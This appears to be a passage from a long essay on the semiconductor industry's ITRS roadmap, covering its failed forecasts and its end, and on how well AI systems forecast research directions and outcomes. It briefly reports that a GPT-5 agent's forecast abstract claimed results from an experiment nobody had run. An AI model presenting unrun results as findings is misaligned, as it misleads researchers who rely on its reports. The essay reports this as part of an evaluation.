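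The later papers include no new causal test that would justify the change. As a US official, Flamm had also helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, so he had some stake in its success. The more cautious 2004 view seems closer to what the evidence supports.

A reasonable guess is that the roadmap produced around a tenth of the fall in microprocessor prices in the late 1990s, but this rests on a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. It looks unlikely that the roadmap had no effect, because the industry moved to a two-year cycle within a few years of SEMATECH adopting that goal and organising suppliers to meet it. A share as large as a quarter also looks unlikely, because the industry would have had to slip to a four-year cycle without the roadmap, despite pressure from Asian rivals and Intel's determination to catch up.

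## Why did the roadmap end, and what did following it cost?

In the 1990s, chipmakers beat the roadmap's dates for smaller features. After about 2003 they fell far short of several of its other projections, and in 2016 the industry associations sponsored their last edition. By then the roadmap had guided research for more than twenty years, and it may have drawn money and people away from work it left out.

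### Clock speed and the heat limit

A clock signal sets the pace at which a processor works, and chipmakers had raised its frequency for decades. Khan (2017), in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, a thesis on how the industry prepared for the end of miniaturisation, reports that the 2003 edition of the ITRS forecast a rise from 3 gigahertz (billion cycles a second) that year to 53 in 2018. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition* (ITRS, 2005) gave the same figure for 2018. The *2007 Edition* (ITRS, 2007) cut it by four-fifths:

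| Year | Clock frequency in the 2005 edition | Clock frequency in the 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 9.3 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| 2013 | 23.0 GHz | 7.3 GHz |
| 2018 | 53.2 GHz | 10.7 GHz |
| 2020 | 73.1 GHz | 12.4 GHz |

In 2020 the fastest processors on general sale ran at a little over 5 gigahertz. The 2005 forecast for that year was about 14 times that speed, and the reduced forecast was still more than twice that speed.

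The ITRS experts calculated the 2005 figures by assuming that a clock cycle would last as long as 12 basic switching operations and that the transistors' switching delay would shrink by 14.7% a year. Since 1/0.853 is about 1.172, the clock would speed up by 17.2% a year. The calculation accounted for how fast the transistors could switch, but not for whether anyone could cool the chip.

The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

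*C × V² × f*

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to change its voltage), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage to 0.7 of their former values. *C* falls to 0.7, *V²* falls to about 0.5, and *f* can rise by a factor of 1.4, so each transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, and the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974.

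If the voltage stays the same, however, each transistor uses as much power as before, and every new node doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage because transistors leak current even when they are off. At room temperature, reducing a transistor's turn-on voltage by 60 millivolts can make it leak up to ten times as much. Khan adds that processor makers had already been lowering voltages more slowly than Dennard's rules required, which made their chips faster but hotter. Competition over speed therefore brought the heat limit closer.

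Intel's Pentium 4 processor reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. That year Intel cancelled the chip's planned successors and began moving to chips with several processors, or cores. Extra cores help only if a program can divide up its work. If a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence, eight cores run the program only 3.3 times as fast as one core would (1/(0.2 + 0.8/8)). HPCwire quoted Tom Conte, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, as saying of the years after 2005 that "we've been getting more transistors but they're really not all that much better".

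The 2005 edition of the roadmap kept its forecast for clock speeds after Intel had changed course. The experts may have extended the trend for lack of an agreed alternative, as their predecessors had in 1994. In 2007 they cut the forecast growth in clock speed to 8% a year so that a chip would use no more than about 200 watts. Khan compared several editions with actual processors and found that transistor gates shrank faster than any of those editions had projected, while clock speeds and chip areas levelled off much earlier than projected.

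### The larger wafer that never came

The roadmap's 2005 edition also scheduled 450-millimetre wafers for volume production in 2012. A wafer that size has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, so chips become cheaper if processing it costs less than 2.25 times as much.

In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, announced that they aimed to have a trial production line for larger wafers by 2012. The *2009 Edition* (ITRS, 2009) moved full production to between 2014 and 2016. One of its working groups noted that production would start in 2018 if wafer suppliers moved no faster than they had with 300-millimetre wafers. According to Khan, the consortium developing the new equipment stalled after Intel and Samsung pulled out, and chipmakers still use 300-millimetre wafers.

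The 2009 experts had seen why toolmakers might doubt that they would sell many 450-millimetre machines. A 300-millimetre factory delivered its promised savings only if its owner invested $4 billion or more, and a 450-millimetre factory would probably cost more still. Few companies could afford one, and those that could would need fewer machines for the same output.

In the earlier example, all five suppliers gained if they all hurried. Here the toolmakers might have lost money even if every other company had met the date. Publishing a date can reassure suppliers that the others will meet it, but it cannot make an investment profitable if it would lose money even then.

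### Extreme ultraviolet light arrives late

The 2007 edition scheduled a half-pitch of 32 nanometres for 2013 and 22 nanometres for 2016. To print such fine lines with the existing 193-nanometre light, manufacturers had to split each pattern into two or more exposures. The 2009 experts estimated that this would almost double the cost of lithography. They called extreme ultraviolet light "the official hope of the industry", but several things it needed were still missing, including powerful light sources, fast resists and flawless masks.

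Chipmakers kept using the old light and paid for the extra exposures. Khan reports that they were still using it for 14- and 16-nanometre chips. From 2013, companies presented data showing that transistors on the newest nodes cost more than those on the previous node, although Intel said its own were still getting cheaper. Chipmakers began using extreme ultraviolet light in volume production only in about 2019.

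The new exposure machines might have taken longer to develop without direct help from customers. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML, the Dutch company developing them, and promised €1.38 billion towards its research. Some of that money was for machines to handle 450-millimetre wafers, which ASML stopped developing the following year. Chipmakers could manage without larger wafers, but they would eventually run out of affordable ways to print finer lines with 193-nanometre light. The experts of 2009 were right about the direction, although the published dates did not hold.

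### The last edition

The number of companies with leading-edge factories fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015, according to a count by the market research firm VLSI Research that Khan cites. This made a public timetable less useful. In the earlier example, a supplier who depended on four others had to be about 80% sure of each. With the same costs and rewards, a supplier who depends on one other needs to be only 40% sure, and the two can also sign a contract, as ASML and its customers did.

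The remaining companies also had less reason to share their plans. Vice's *Moore's Law Gets an Expiration Date* reports that buyers such as Apple and Qualcomm increasingly decided what chips had to do. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at VLSI Research, said these companies did not want to "sit in a room and talk about what their needs are". Some large buyers had started designing chips themselves, so a supplier at the same meeting might also be a competitor.

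Agreeing on one pace had also become harder. The 2005 edition dropped the technology node as the industry's main pacesetter because processors and flash memory no longer advanced at the same pace as DRAM. The 2009 edition put flash on a two-year cycle until 2010 and processors on a two-year cycle until 2013, with DRAM already on a three-year cycle.

Intel and its Asian rivals then disagreed over how fast to introduce new nodes. In 2015 Intel said that its last two had each taken about two and a half years, while TSMC and Samsung kept introducing them quickly. Intel had planned its 10-nanometre process for 2015 but did not sell the chips in volume until 2019. It had tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one step, without extreme ultraviolet light. Most American makers of 64K memory chips had made a similar mistake forty years earlier. Intel had done more than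 any other firm to set the pace and was no longer keeping to it, but most of its delay came after the roadmap closed, so the delay cannot be the main reason for the closure.

The roadmap's sponsors left in stages. According to Khan, SEMATECH and the Semiconductor Research Corporation last supported the 2013 edition. In February 2016, the *Nature* article *The chips are down for Moore's law* reported that the industry would soon stop pursuing the law. The US Semiconductor Industry Association sponsored its last edition that July.

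Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2016) reports that as recently as 2014, the roadmap's contributors expected miniaturisation to continue until at least 2028. The final edition put the end at 2021. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) explains that engineers could make smaller transistors, but that the contributors thought doing so would no longer be profitable.

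That forecast could have been self-fulfilling if suppliers had believed it and stopped developing finer equipment. But they kept developing it, and features continued to shrink after 2021, though slowly.

### The IRDS and today's nodes

IEEE began the successor roadmap, the IRDS, in May 2016, and Gargini, who had chaired the ITRS, stayed in charge. The ITRS had already replaced its 17 working groups with seven broader teams, according to Semiconductor Digest. The IRDS widened the scope further to include cloud computing, mobile devices and the environmental effects of chip factories. It still looks 15 years ahead and aims to help universities, manufacturers and suppliers coordinate, but no equivalent of SEMATECH adopts it as a plan and spends money on it.

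The roadmap's experts are still better at predicting which technologies chipmakers will adopt than when they will adopt them. HPCwire notes that the final ITRS forecast that in about 2019 chipmakers would adopt gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the current-carrying channel. Samsung began producing them in 2022 and TSMC in 2025.

Node names no longer give the size of any particular feature. In the 2022 edition of the IRDS, a "3-nanometre" chip has gates 48 nanometres apart and its finest metal lines 24 nanometres apart. Under the old half-pitch definition, it would be called a 12-nanometre chip.

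The leading chipmakers have also returned to an interval of nearly three years between process generations. TSMC began volume production of its 5-nanometre process in 2020, its 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometre at the end of 2025, and has scheduled the next full node, A14, for 2028. Intel and Samsung also began making chips with their competing processes in 2025.

Each step now achieves less, too. A new node once doubled the number of transistors in a given area, but TSMC says its 2-nanometre process increases the density of a typical chip by only about 15% over an improved version of its 3-nanometre one.

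### Research outside the roadmap

The 1992 roadmap covered only mainstream silicon technology, known as CMOS. It set no requirements for chips made of other semiconductors, such as gallium arsenide, or for computers that did not use transistors. This narrow scope was reasonable for a document meant to help companies make their next few generations of chips, but it became a problem when funders also used the roadmap to decide what universities should study.

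Some contributors saw the danger early. Khan found a warning in the 1994 edition, under the heading "Needs Not Addressed", that the industry was not doing enough to understand how far transistors could shrink. The 1997 edition barely mentioned the subject. Meanwhile, a study for the industry association had concluded that companies and government were spending too little on long-term research. The Semiconductor Research Corporation then set up a programme that gave professors more freedom, but most of its projects also stayed within silicon CMOS for much of the next decade.

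Khan's best evidence that the roadmap affected how researchers thought comes from the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative. Chipmakers founded it in 2005 to find a replacement for the field-effect transistor (FET), the kind in almost every modern chip. Its first director, Jeff Welser, told Khan that for a couple of years professors kept proposing FETs made of new materials. He recalled telling them, "We said we don't want an FET." The industry had rejected their more unusual ideas for so long that they did not believe it now wanted something different.

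This is one funder's memory, but it shows that removing a requirement may not undo its effects. The professors had built up their skills, equipment and reputations under the old rules, and had good reason to suspect the rules would return.

The narrowing had other causes besides the roadmap. AT&T's Bell Labs changed direction after the government broke up the company in the 1980s, General Electric gave up RCA's main laboratory, and Texas Instruments closed its central research organisation in the 1990s. Intel never had such an organisation. In *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2017), Mody finds that the chip industry had been drawing American researchers towards shorter-term and more commercial work since the 1960s. The roadmap probably strengthened a change that had started decades earlier.

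### A weak search for a successor

The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative had little money for such a difficult task. Khan reports that NIST contributed $2.75 million a year until 2012, and each member company paid about $1 million a year. States and universities also contributed. SEMATECH had started with $200 million a year to improve a technology that already worked.

Despite its small budget, the initiative got researchers at 34 universities thinking about the problem, according to Tom Theis of IBM, who later directed it. He said that IBM could have hired far fewer people with the money it contributed. But in 2011 the initiative's managers asked the research centres to concentrate on fewer devices. One centre went from 21 lead researchers working on four kinds of device to 14 working on two.

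To choose among the devices, the initiative estimated how fast each would perform a standard task, such as adding numbers, and how much energy and space it would need. Few devices had working prototypes, so many estimates were uncertain. Physicists learned from the comparisons what chipmakers needed, and the results showed that the wiring between devices often mattered more than the devices themselves. But the comparisons could have put unusual devices at a disadvantage, because a device that is poor at ordinary arithmetic might be good at another kind of computing.

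Some of the people running the initiative also helped write the ITRS chapter on experimental devices. Khan found that technologies from 1990s government programmes disappeared from that chapter, while concepts the initiative was funding appeared. The new choices may well have been better, but a reader could have taken the chapter as an independent judgement of which devices looked promising, when some contributors were already funding research on them. If other laboratories followed the chapter, their accumulating work would also have made its forecast seem more accurate.

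By the end of 2017 nobody had found a replacement for the silicon transistor. The task may have been too hard for any institution. Many of the recent gains have instead come from specialised chips made of ordinary transistors. Khan mentions two kinds used for machine learning, graphics processors and a chip that Google designed. An organisation looking for a replacement for the transistor was unlikely to find those.

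### The firms that stopped making leading chips

Keeping to the timetable also required factories that fewer and fewer companies could afford. AMD spun off its factories in 2009 as a new company, GlobalFoundries. IBM paid GlobalFoundries to take over its chip plants, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up on the next leading-edge node. That left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel developing the most advanced processors.

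The roadmap was probably not responsible for all of this. A slower schedule would have given smaller manufacturers more years to recover the cost of each factory, but TSMC or Intel could have moved faster anyway. A company could also stop manufacturing and stay in the industry, as AMD did by designing processors and paying TSMC to make them. Computer makers now depend on very few factories, but design companies can use the best manufacturing technology without building a factory.

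### The case for convergence

The strongest defence of the roadmap is that chip equipment is very expensive to develop, and the cost per machine falls when chipmakers all buy the same one. Suppose a new exposure tool costs $1 billion to develop and chipmakers need 200 of them. The price of each machine then has to include $5 million for development. If the industry splits evenly between two incompatible tools, it spends $2 billion on development, or $10 million per machine. The second design would have to be much better, or be useful insurance against the failure of the first, to justify the extra cost.

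When the industry switched to 300-millimetre wafers, for example, toolmakers gave up their own systems for moving wafers around a factory and adopted a common container and loading port, according to the roadmap's 2009 edition. Chipmakers could then connect machines from different suppliers without designing a new interface each time.

Shared technology also helped discoveries spread. IBM spent decades on the basic research behind copper wiring for chips. Within a few years of its success, companies that had done none of that research were using copper too, and Khan cites a finding that the industry's consortia sped up the transfer. This saved other companies from repeating IBM's work, but a company that sees its rivals benefit so quickly may be less willing to pay for the next such project, especially if it will take decades.

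The roadmap was not the only reason the industry neglected alternatives to silicon. In the 1970s, well before any roadmap, IBM worked on a superconducting computer, but silicon improved so quickly that the project lost its advantage. ITRS experts reviewed experimental devices in 2001 and 2003 and expected none of them to beat CMOS on speed, energy, density and cost together.

### What would show that a better technology was lost?

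Those reviews do not settle the matter, because a technology with a better future can look worse for a long time. Suppose silicon becomes 30% cheaper each year, while a rival technology starts out ten times as expensive but becomes 40% cheaper each year. The rival catches up after *t* years, when

*10 × 0.6*^*t* *= 0.7*^*t*

which gives a *t* of about 15, the whole length of a roadmap. Until then, anyone who compared the two on current cost would prefer silicon. But the rival would need money and customers throughout those 15 years to keep improving at that rate, and most new technologies never do so well. Its supporters would have had to convince funders that it was the exception.

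To show that the roadmap caused a loss, a historian would need to identify a particular technology, make a good case that it would have beaten silicon with a realistic amount of support, and show that the roadmap kept that support away. The records of grant committees could help. If committees turned down projects for not fitting the roadmap, and similar projects did well with other funders, the roadmap probably did some harm. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

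DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for alternatives that the industry mostly ignored. Its programmes for technology beyond silicon had about $80 million in 2005 and 2006, and they did not produce a replacement for silicon either. This is some evidence that the industry did not overlook an easy success, but we can infer little from it about technologies that would have needed billions.

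Electron-beam lithography is a more specific candidate. A machine with many electron beams can draw a pattern directly on the wafer, without a mask. In 2009 the ITRS experts thought it would be the most economical method if its developers could make it fast enough at a reasonable cost. Mapper, a Dutch company building such machines, went bankrupt in 2018, after chipmakers had put far more money into extreme ultraviolet light. Mapper might have failed with any budget, because drawing billions of features with electron beams is slow. An engineer with access to its test results could estimate how many wafers an hour its last machines could process and how much it would have cost to make them competitive.

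## How well can AI forecast research directions?

Forecasting a research direction can mean predicting its attention, which is how much researchers will work on or cite it, or its payoff, which is how much the work will achieve. In the 1990s, anyone funding a successor to optical lithography had to judge payoff, specifically whether extreme ultraviolet light or electron beams would work better. That was a separate question from which would attract more researchers.

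AI systems now forecast both how much attention research directions will get and what they will achieve. Forecasts of attention are much easier to test, because every new paper and citation adds to a public record. To test a forecast of results, somebody has to do the research, so nobody learns what the untried ideas would have achieved.

### Attention as growth and citations

Forecasts of attention are older than today's language models. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities, using the citations between them. They then forecast which communities would increase their share of the world's publications by more than 8% a year over three years. They scored the results as meteorologists score warnings of extreme weather:

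*score = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)*

A US intelligence research programme had earlier decided that a forecasting system would be minimally useful if a third of its forecasts came true and it identified half of the real cases. That means two false alarms and one miss for every hit, which gives a score of 25% when hits are divided by the total of all three. Klavans and colleagues scored above 25% in six of nine broad fields.

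Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, built a graph of 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics, linking two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both in its title or abstract. For each pair that nobody had yet studied together, a neural network used 141 measurements, such as how many citations each concept had attracted, to predict whether the pair would collect at least a certain number of citations in the next three years.

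In most tests, the network had a better than 90% chance of ranking a random pair that reached the threshold above a random pair that did not, compared with 50% for guessing. But the average pair collected only 0.029 citations, so the network could do well largely by identifying pairs that nobody would study. In a harder test, Gu and Krenn used only pairs that researchers later linked. The network had to separate pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, and its chance of ranking the more cited pair higher fell to about 67% on later data. Among about 694 million unstudied pairs, its top recommendation was "renewable energy" with "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call "a very high-risk bet".

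### Forecasting papers before anyone writes them

Language models can describe a future paper in words instead of naming two concepts. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, collected about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025, along with their authors' earlier work. Systems could learn from the first year and had to forecast the second. There are seven tasks:

| What the system forecasts | Measure | Simple method | Best result |
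|---|---|---|---|
| A paper's title and abstract, from its key references | Similarity to the real paper, from 1 to 10 | 4.31 | 5.86 |
| A first author's co-authors | Share of top guesses that are right | 28% | 34% |
| The earlier papers a team will build on | Share of top guesses that are right | 5% | 7% |
| The earlier papers that later work will combine with a given paper | Share of top guesses that are right | 16% | 19% |
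| A paper's citations in its first year | Correlation with the real number | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| The change in a topic's share of papers | Share of variation explained | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| The change in a pair of topics' share of papers | Share of variation explained | 0.19 | 0.19 |

AI agents did best on the first five tasks. Some searched the earlier literature, and others spent up to 12 hours designing and testing their own prediction methods. The citation forecasts were still off by 4.3 citations on average, when the average paper received fewer than six. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple statistical methods for topics. Extending a straight line through past months worked best for pairs of topics and nearly best for single topics.

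None of the seven tasks tests whether the research in a paper succeeded. The first task comes closest to forecasting a research direction.

The system received the titles and abstracts of six papers. Three presented sets of test questions: ordinary reading questions, questions with false assumptions, and questions about documents that language models had not seen in training. Two were about whether models can identify questions they cannot answer. The sixth reported that models represent true and false statements along roughly straight lines, or "directions", in their internal activity.

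In September 2025, researchers published the real paper that built on these six. They found a direction that marks questions a model cannot answer, and used it to control whether the model declined to answer.

OpenAI's GPT-4o forecast a general system for detecting and correcting faulty questions, which addressed the right problem but missed the method. An agent built on the later GPT-5, which could also search the collection for anything published before the real paper, forecast a paper called "Answerability Directions". That paper would find a direction for unanswerable questions and use it to make the model abstain.

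Another language model then compared each forecast with the real abstract, scoring GPT-4o's forecast 4 out of 10 and the GPT-5 agent's 9. A paraphrase of a real abstract scores 10, and a random paper from the same broad category scores 1.27. A paper's own references, chosen at random, score 4.31 on average, so GPT-4o's forecast was no better here than a copy of one of the six papers it was given. The best system averages 5.86, which is only about 27% of the way from 4.31 to 10.

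The task also reveals much of the answer. A real forecaster would not know which six papers the future authors would build on, and one of the six already suggested directions. When systems had to guess the references themselves, only about 7% of their top guesses were right. The GPT-5 agent's abstract earned its 9 for describing similar work, but it also reported that its method reduced errors, although nobody had run the experiment.

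### Vague forecasts and crowded fields

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave each system a field's papers up to a cutoff date, but not the future papers' references, and asked it for five ideas. They compared the ideas with papers from the next three to four months. The test covered 52 machine-learning topics at 12 cutoff dates, for 624 sets of forecasts.

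For each idea, a search tool found the ten most similar later papers. A language model then rated each paper from 0 to 3 on whether it addressed the same problem (*P*), used the same method (*M*) and carried out the specific idea (*S*). A paper matched if

*P + M ≥ 5 and S ≥ 2*

Some of the results were:

| Model and what it read | Sets with at least one match | Share of the five ideas that matched |
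|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, recent abstracts | 49% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1, a summary of recent papers | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, a summary of recent papers | 95% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a summary of recent papers | 53% | 17% |

The small Qwen2.5 model seems unlikely to have so much more foresight than both GPT-4.1 and a newer Qwen model. Li and colleagues found that its ideas were vaguer, averaging about 6.5 on a 12-point scale of generality, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.1's. Across the models they rated, the vaguest ideas matched a later paper 41% of the time and the most specific ones 21%. Li and colleagues could not tell how much of Qwen2.5's advantage came from vagueness.

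Because so many papers come out, making an idea slightly vaguer can greatly increase the chance that at least one of them matches it. Suppose 300 papers appear after the cutoff, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of matching a specific idea. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%. If a vaguer idea has a 0.5% chance of matching each paper, the chance of at least one match is 78%.

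It is also unclear what should count as a match. In an earlier study by the same group, eight people judged pairs of ideas and papers and agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance.

In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much lower hit rates, using a different standard. Their system keeps notes on a field, updates them with two months of new papers at a time, and proposes about three hypotheses after each update. On 50 machine-learning topics, 5.8% of its hypotheses matched a later paper, compared with 3.0% when a model read all the papers at once. The matching hypotheses came an average of 404 days before the papers they resembled.

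The system had at least one match in 36 of the 50 topics, compared with 15 for the simpler method. The system's share of topics is far higher than 5.8% mostly because it made about 17 attempts per topic. If each attempt independently had a 5.8% chance of matching, about 32 of the 50 topics would have at least one match.

The forecasts matched later work most often when a field was already converging. Hypotheses prompted by several recent papers reaching similar conclusions matched 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for those prompted by contradictory findings. Tao and colleagues also built a version that explicitly tracked how a field was changing. Its hypotheses were more original, but only 1.4% matched. This kind of test counts an unmatched idea as a failure whether the idea was bad or nobody tried it.

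Tao and colleagues warn that "uncritical use could amplify herding around already-popular directions". Their system favours ideas that fit where the field is heading, so it could disadvantage new work that nobody is likely to follow up soon. They add that an additional researcher contributes least when a field is converging, which is when the system predicts best.

Ajith and colleagues saw a related problem when they had their systems simulate a year of papers. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones and increasingly resembled earlier simulated papers, which is consistent with the argument of *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026).

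Better information may not improve AI forecasts much. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares what groups of AI agents propose with what research communities later published, and finds little gain from richer context or larger groups. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to make 500 forward-looking decisions about AI research. The agents sometimes cited the relevant evidence and still forecast the wrong direction. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. But in Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 matched many more papers after it had summarised the literature, so how a system uses its information does seem to matter.

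### What an attention score leaves out

Suppose a field has 100 possible directions. 20 will become popular, and a possibly different 20 would pay off if enough people tried them, with no relation between popularity and payoff. A system that names all 20 popular directions gets a perfect score for predicting attention, but only about four of its picks will pay off, no more than if it had picked at random. Researchers will mostly ignore the other 16 or so good directions, so nobody will find out that the system missed them.

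This is an extreme case, because researchers presumably have some idea of what is worth doing. If half the popular directions would succeed, following the forecast would produce ten successes. But the system would be relying on the researchers' judgement, and an attention score does not measure how good that judgement is. A laboratory that joins a popular direction may also only duplicate work that others were about to do.

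A system trained on chip research in 1995 could have scored well by forecasting that American universities would continue to work on silicon, because their funders were asking applicants to show how their projects fitted the roadmap. That forecast would not have helped anyone judge whether the money would have been better spent on another material.

Citations reflect the value of research a little more closely, since researchers often cite work they found useful. But they also cite work because it is well known or because they disagree with it. Li and colleagues state that their score does not measure scientific value.

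### Predicting which idea will work

Researchers can test a model's forecasts of research results without running new experiments if they use ideas that somebody has already tried. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gives a model two AI research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asks it to predict which worked better. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers.

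In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. They showed each model every test pair twice, once in each order, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. Random guessing would therefore be correct 25% of the time.

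| Model | Language tasks | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training on research results | 25% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on research results | 77% | 46% |

Training helped a small model beat GPT-5 on language tasks, but not in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Some of the skill did carry over to the pairs from the 2025 study, where a trained version scored 67%, compared with 51% for an earlier system built on GPT-4.1.

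The leaderboards contain only ideas that somebody finished and reported. A funder has to choose among proposals, many of which will fail, and this may be easier or harder than comparing finished ideas. Newer ideas also tend to beat older ones, and most of the trained models leaned towards the newer idea on the easiest pairs. One version had to explain its answers, and its explanations sometimes gave an idea's recency as the reason it was better, although the descriptions included no dates.

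Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test in *AI Research Preference Models*, using an AI agent that writes machine-learning programs and tries to improve them. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a model chose which one to run by comparing them in a knockout tournament. The researchers had the model rank the candidates rather than predict their results because they had found that language models were unreliable at such predictions.

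Across 20 tasks, on a scale where 1 equals the best published result, choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684. Choosing by reasoning alone raised it to 0.711, and running small pilot experiments first raised it to 0.729. An agent that could run all 15 candidates and keep the best, with only the winner's computing time counted, scored 0.748. Reasoning achieved about 42% of this possible gain over random choice, and pilot experiments about 70%. Both methods took about 15 hours to match random choice's 24-hour score.

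*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on the same eight research problems. Each participant, human or model, proposed experiments one at a time, and the same AI programmer ran them all. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts, so it could reach in about 17 hours a score that took an expert 40. The 2.3 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

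By this measure, the leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. The ratio of their final scores to the experts' has grown much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months since 2023.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found weaker evidence of good judgement when models had to choose before seeing any results. Six models read seven recent papers about language technology and proposed 415 small experiments. They set a threshold for each experiment, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked their proposals. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment, even the lowest-ranked.

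Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The models scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have got by always forecasting the usual pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments did about as well as the copy that had designed them.

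The models' top choice was the most valuable of their five experiments in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But this was only slightly better than choosing the experiment the model wrote down first. AI auditors judged which experiments were valuable, so the result may partly reflect preferences they share with the models.

Many of the proposals were predictable. About 44% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models wrote after reading only the paper, and reviewers thought that 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models each made one attempt alone and one as a team, and all eight attempts began with the same check of a mathematical argument.

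Jaffe and Sherburn's result is compatible with Kanke's. Models in Jaffe and Sherburn's test could learn from each experiment before choosing the next and could use a numerical score to see whether they were improving, while models in Kanke's test had to commit themselves in advance. Pilot experiments also helped in Foster and colleagues' test. Models now seem good at searching when they get quick feedback, but there is much less evidence that they can pick a good direction without it.

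The problems in these tests take hours or days to solve. They resemble a chipmaker's choice of which resist recipe to try next. The choice between extreme ultraviolet light and electron beams, however, was a bet on two decades of work, and no test of this kind could have settled it in advance.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) describes the most direct trial of AI-generated ideas. In the trial, 43 recruited researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards.

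The AI system had written about 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, so a model had already picked out the ones it considered best. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the reviewers' average scores for how effective the ideas would be, and then how effective they were:

| Source of the idea | Before anyone tried it | After |
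|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human expert | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost the advantage they had had on paper, but they were not clearly worse, since the difference in effectiveness afterwards was not statistically significant. The human reviewers had also been too optimistic about the AI ideas, perhaps because they had to guess how the experiments would turn out.

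One likely reason is the way the system chose its ideas. Suppose a judge's score is an idea's true quality plus a random error, and both vary equally from one idea to the next. An idea that scores two points above average is then expected to be only one point better than average. If the judge picks the highest-scoring ideas out of thousands, about half of their apparent advantage will come from error. People may make some of the same errors as the model if a well-written proposal impresses both.

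Language models also tend to judge leniently. Kanke cites one study in which models were strongly biased towards approving research proposals when assessing their soundness, and another in which models' preferences matched experts' only slightly more often than chance.

The ideas in that trial came from older models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises a later six-day trial in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers on open problems. The agent had a computing budget but no scientific help. It did a lot of engineering, but neither of its two papers made real progress on its problem, and experts rejected both. Two papers are too few to show how often such projects fail, and the rejections do not show whether the agent chose poor ideas or carried out good ones badly.

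## Would AI labs follow a shared forecast as chipmakers did?

People can coordinate on a forecast that is not very accurate. SEMATECH and Intel planned around the chip roadmaps, although most of the dates in the 1994 edition were wrong. The weak record of AI systems at picking long-term research directions therefore doesn't settle whether laboratories would follow their advice. That depends more on the conditions that gave the roadmaps their influence, and AI-made direction forecasts meet few of them so far:

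| Condition | Chip roadmaps | AI-made direction forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed measure | Feature size, bits per chip, cost per square centimetre | None for how promising a direction is |
| Parts that had to arrive together | Resists, masks, optics and tools from separate companies | Common in computing hardware, less so among research ideas |
| Publication that everyone saw | A free public document | Mostly private answers |
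| Funders who acted on it | SEMATECH, the Semiconductor Research Corporation, Intel | No clear case yet |
| A penalty for lagging | Lost customers and falling prices | Severe for weaker models, unclear for ignoring a recommended direction |
| Regular revision | New editions every two or three years | Frequent new models, but no record of what changed in their advice |
| Legal protection | Partial, for joint research | Similar for joint research, disputed for agreements to slow down |

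AI labs most clearly meet the condition that lagging carries a penalty, but the penalty works differently than it did in chipmaking. A chipmaker could not make the next generation of chips without the next generation of tools, whereas an AI lab that ignores a fashionable research direction may reach the same capability by another route. AI labs also do much of their research in-house, so they seldom have to wait for a rival to finish something.

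### The search for a shared measure

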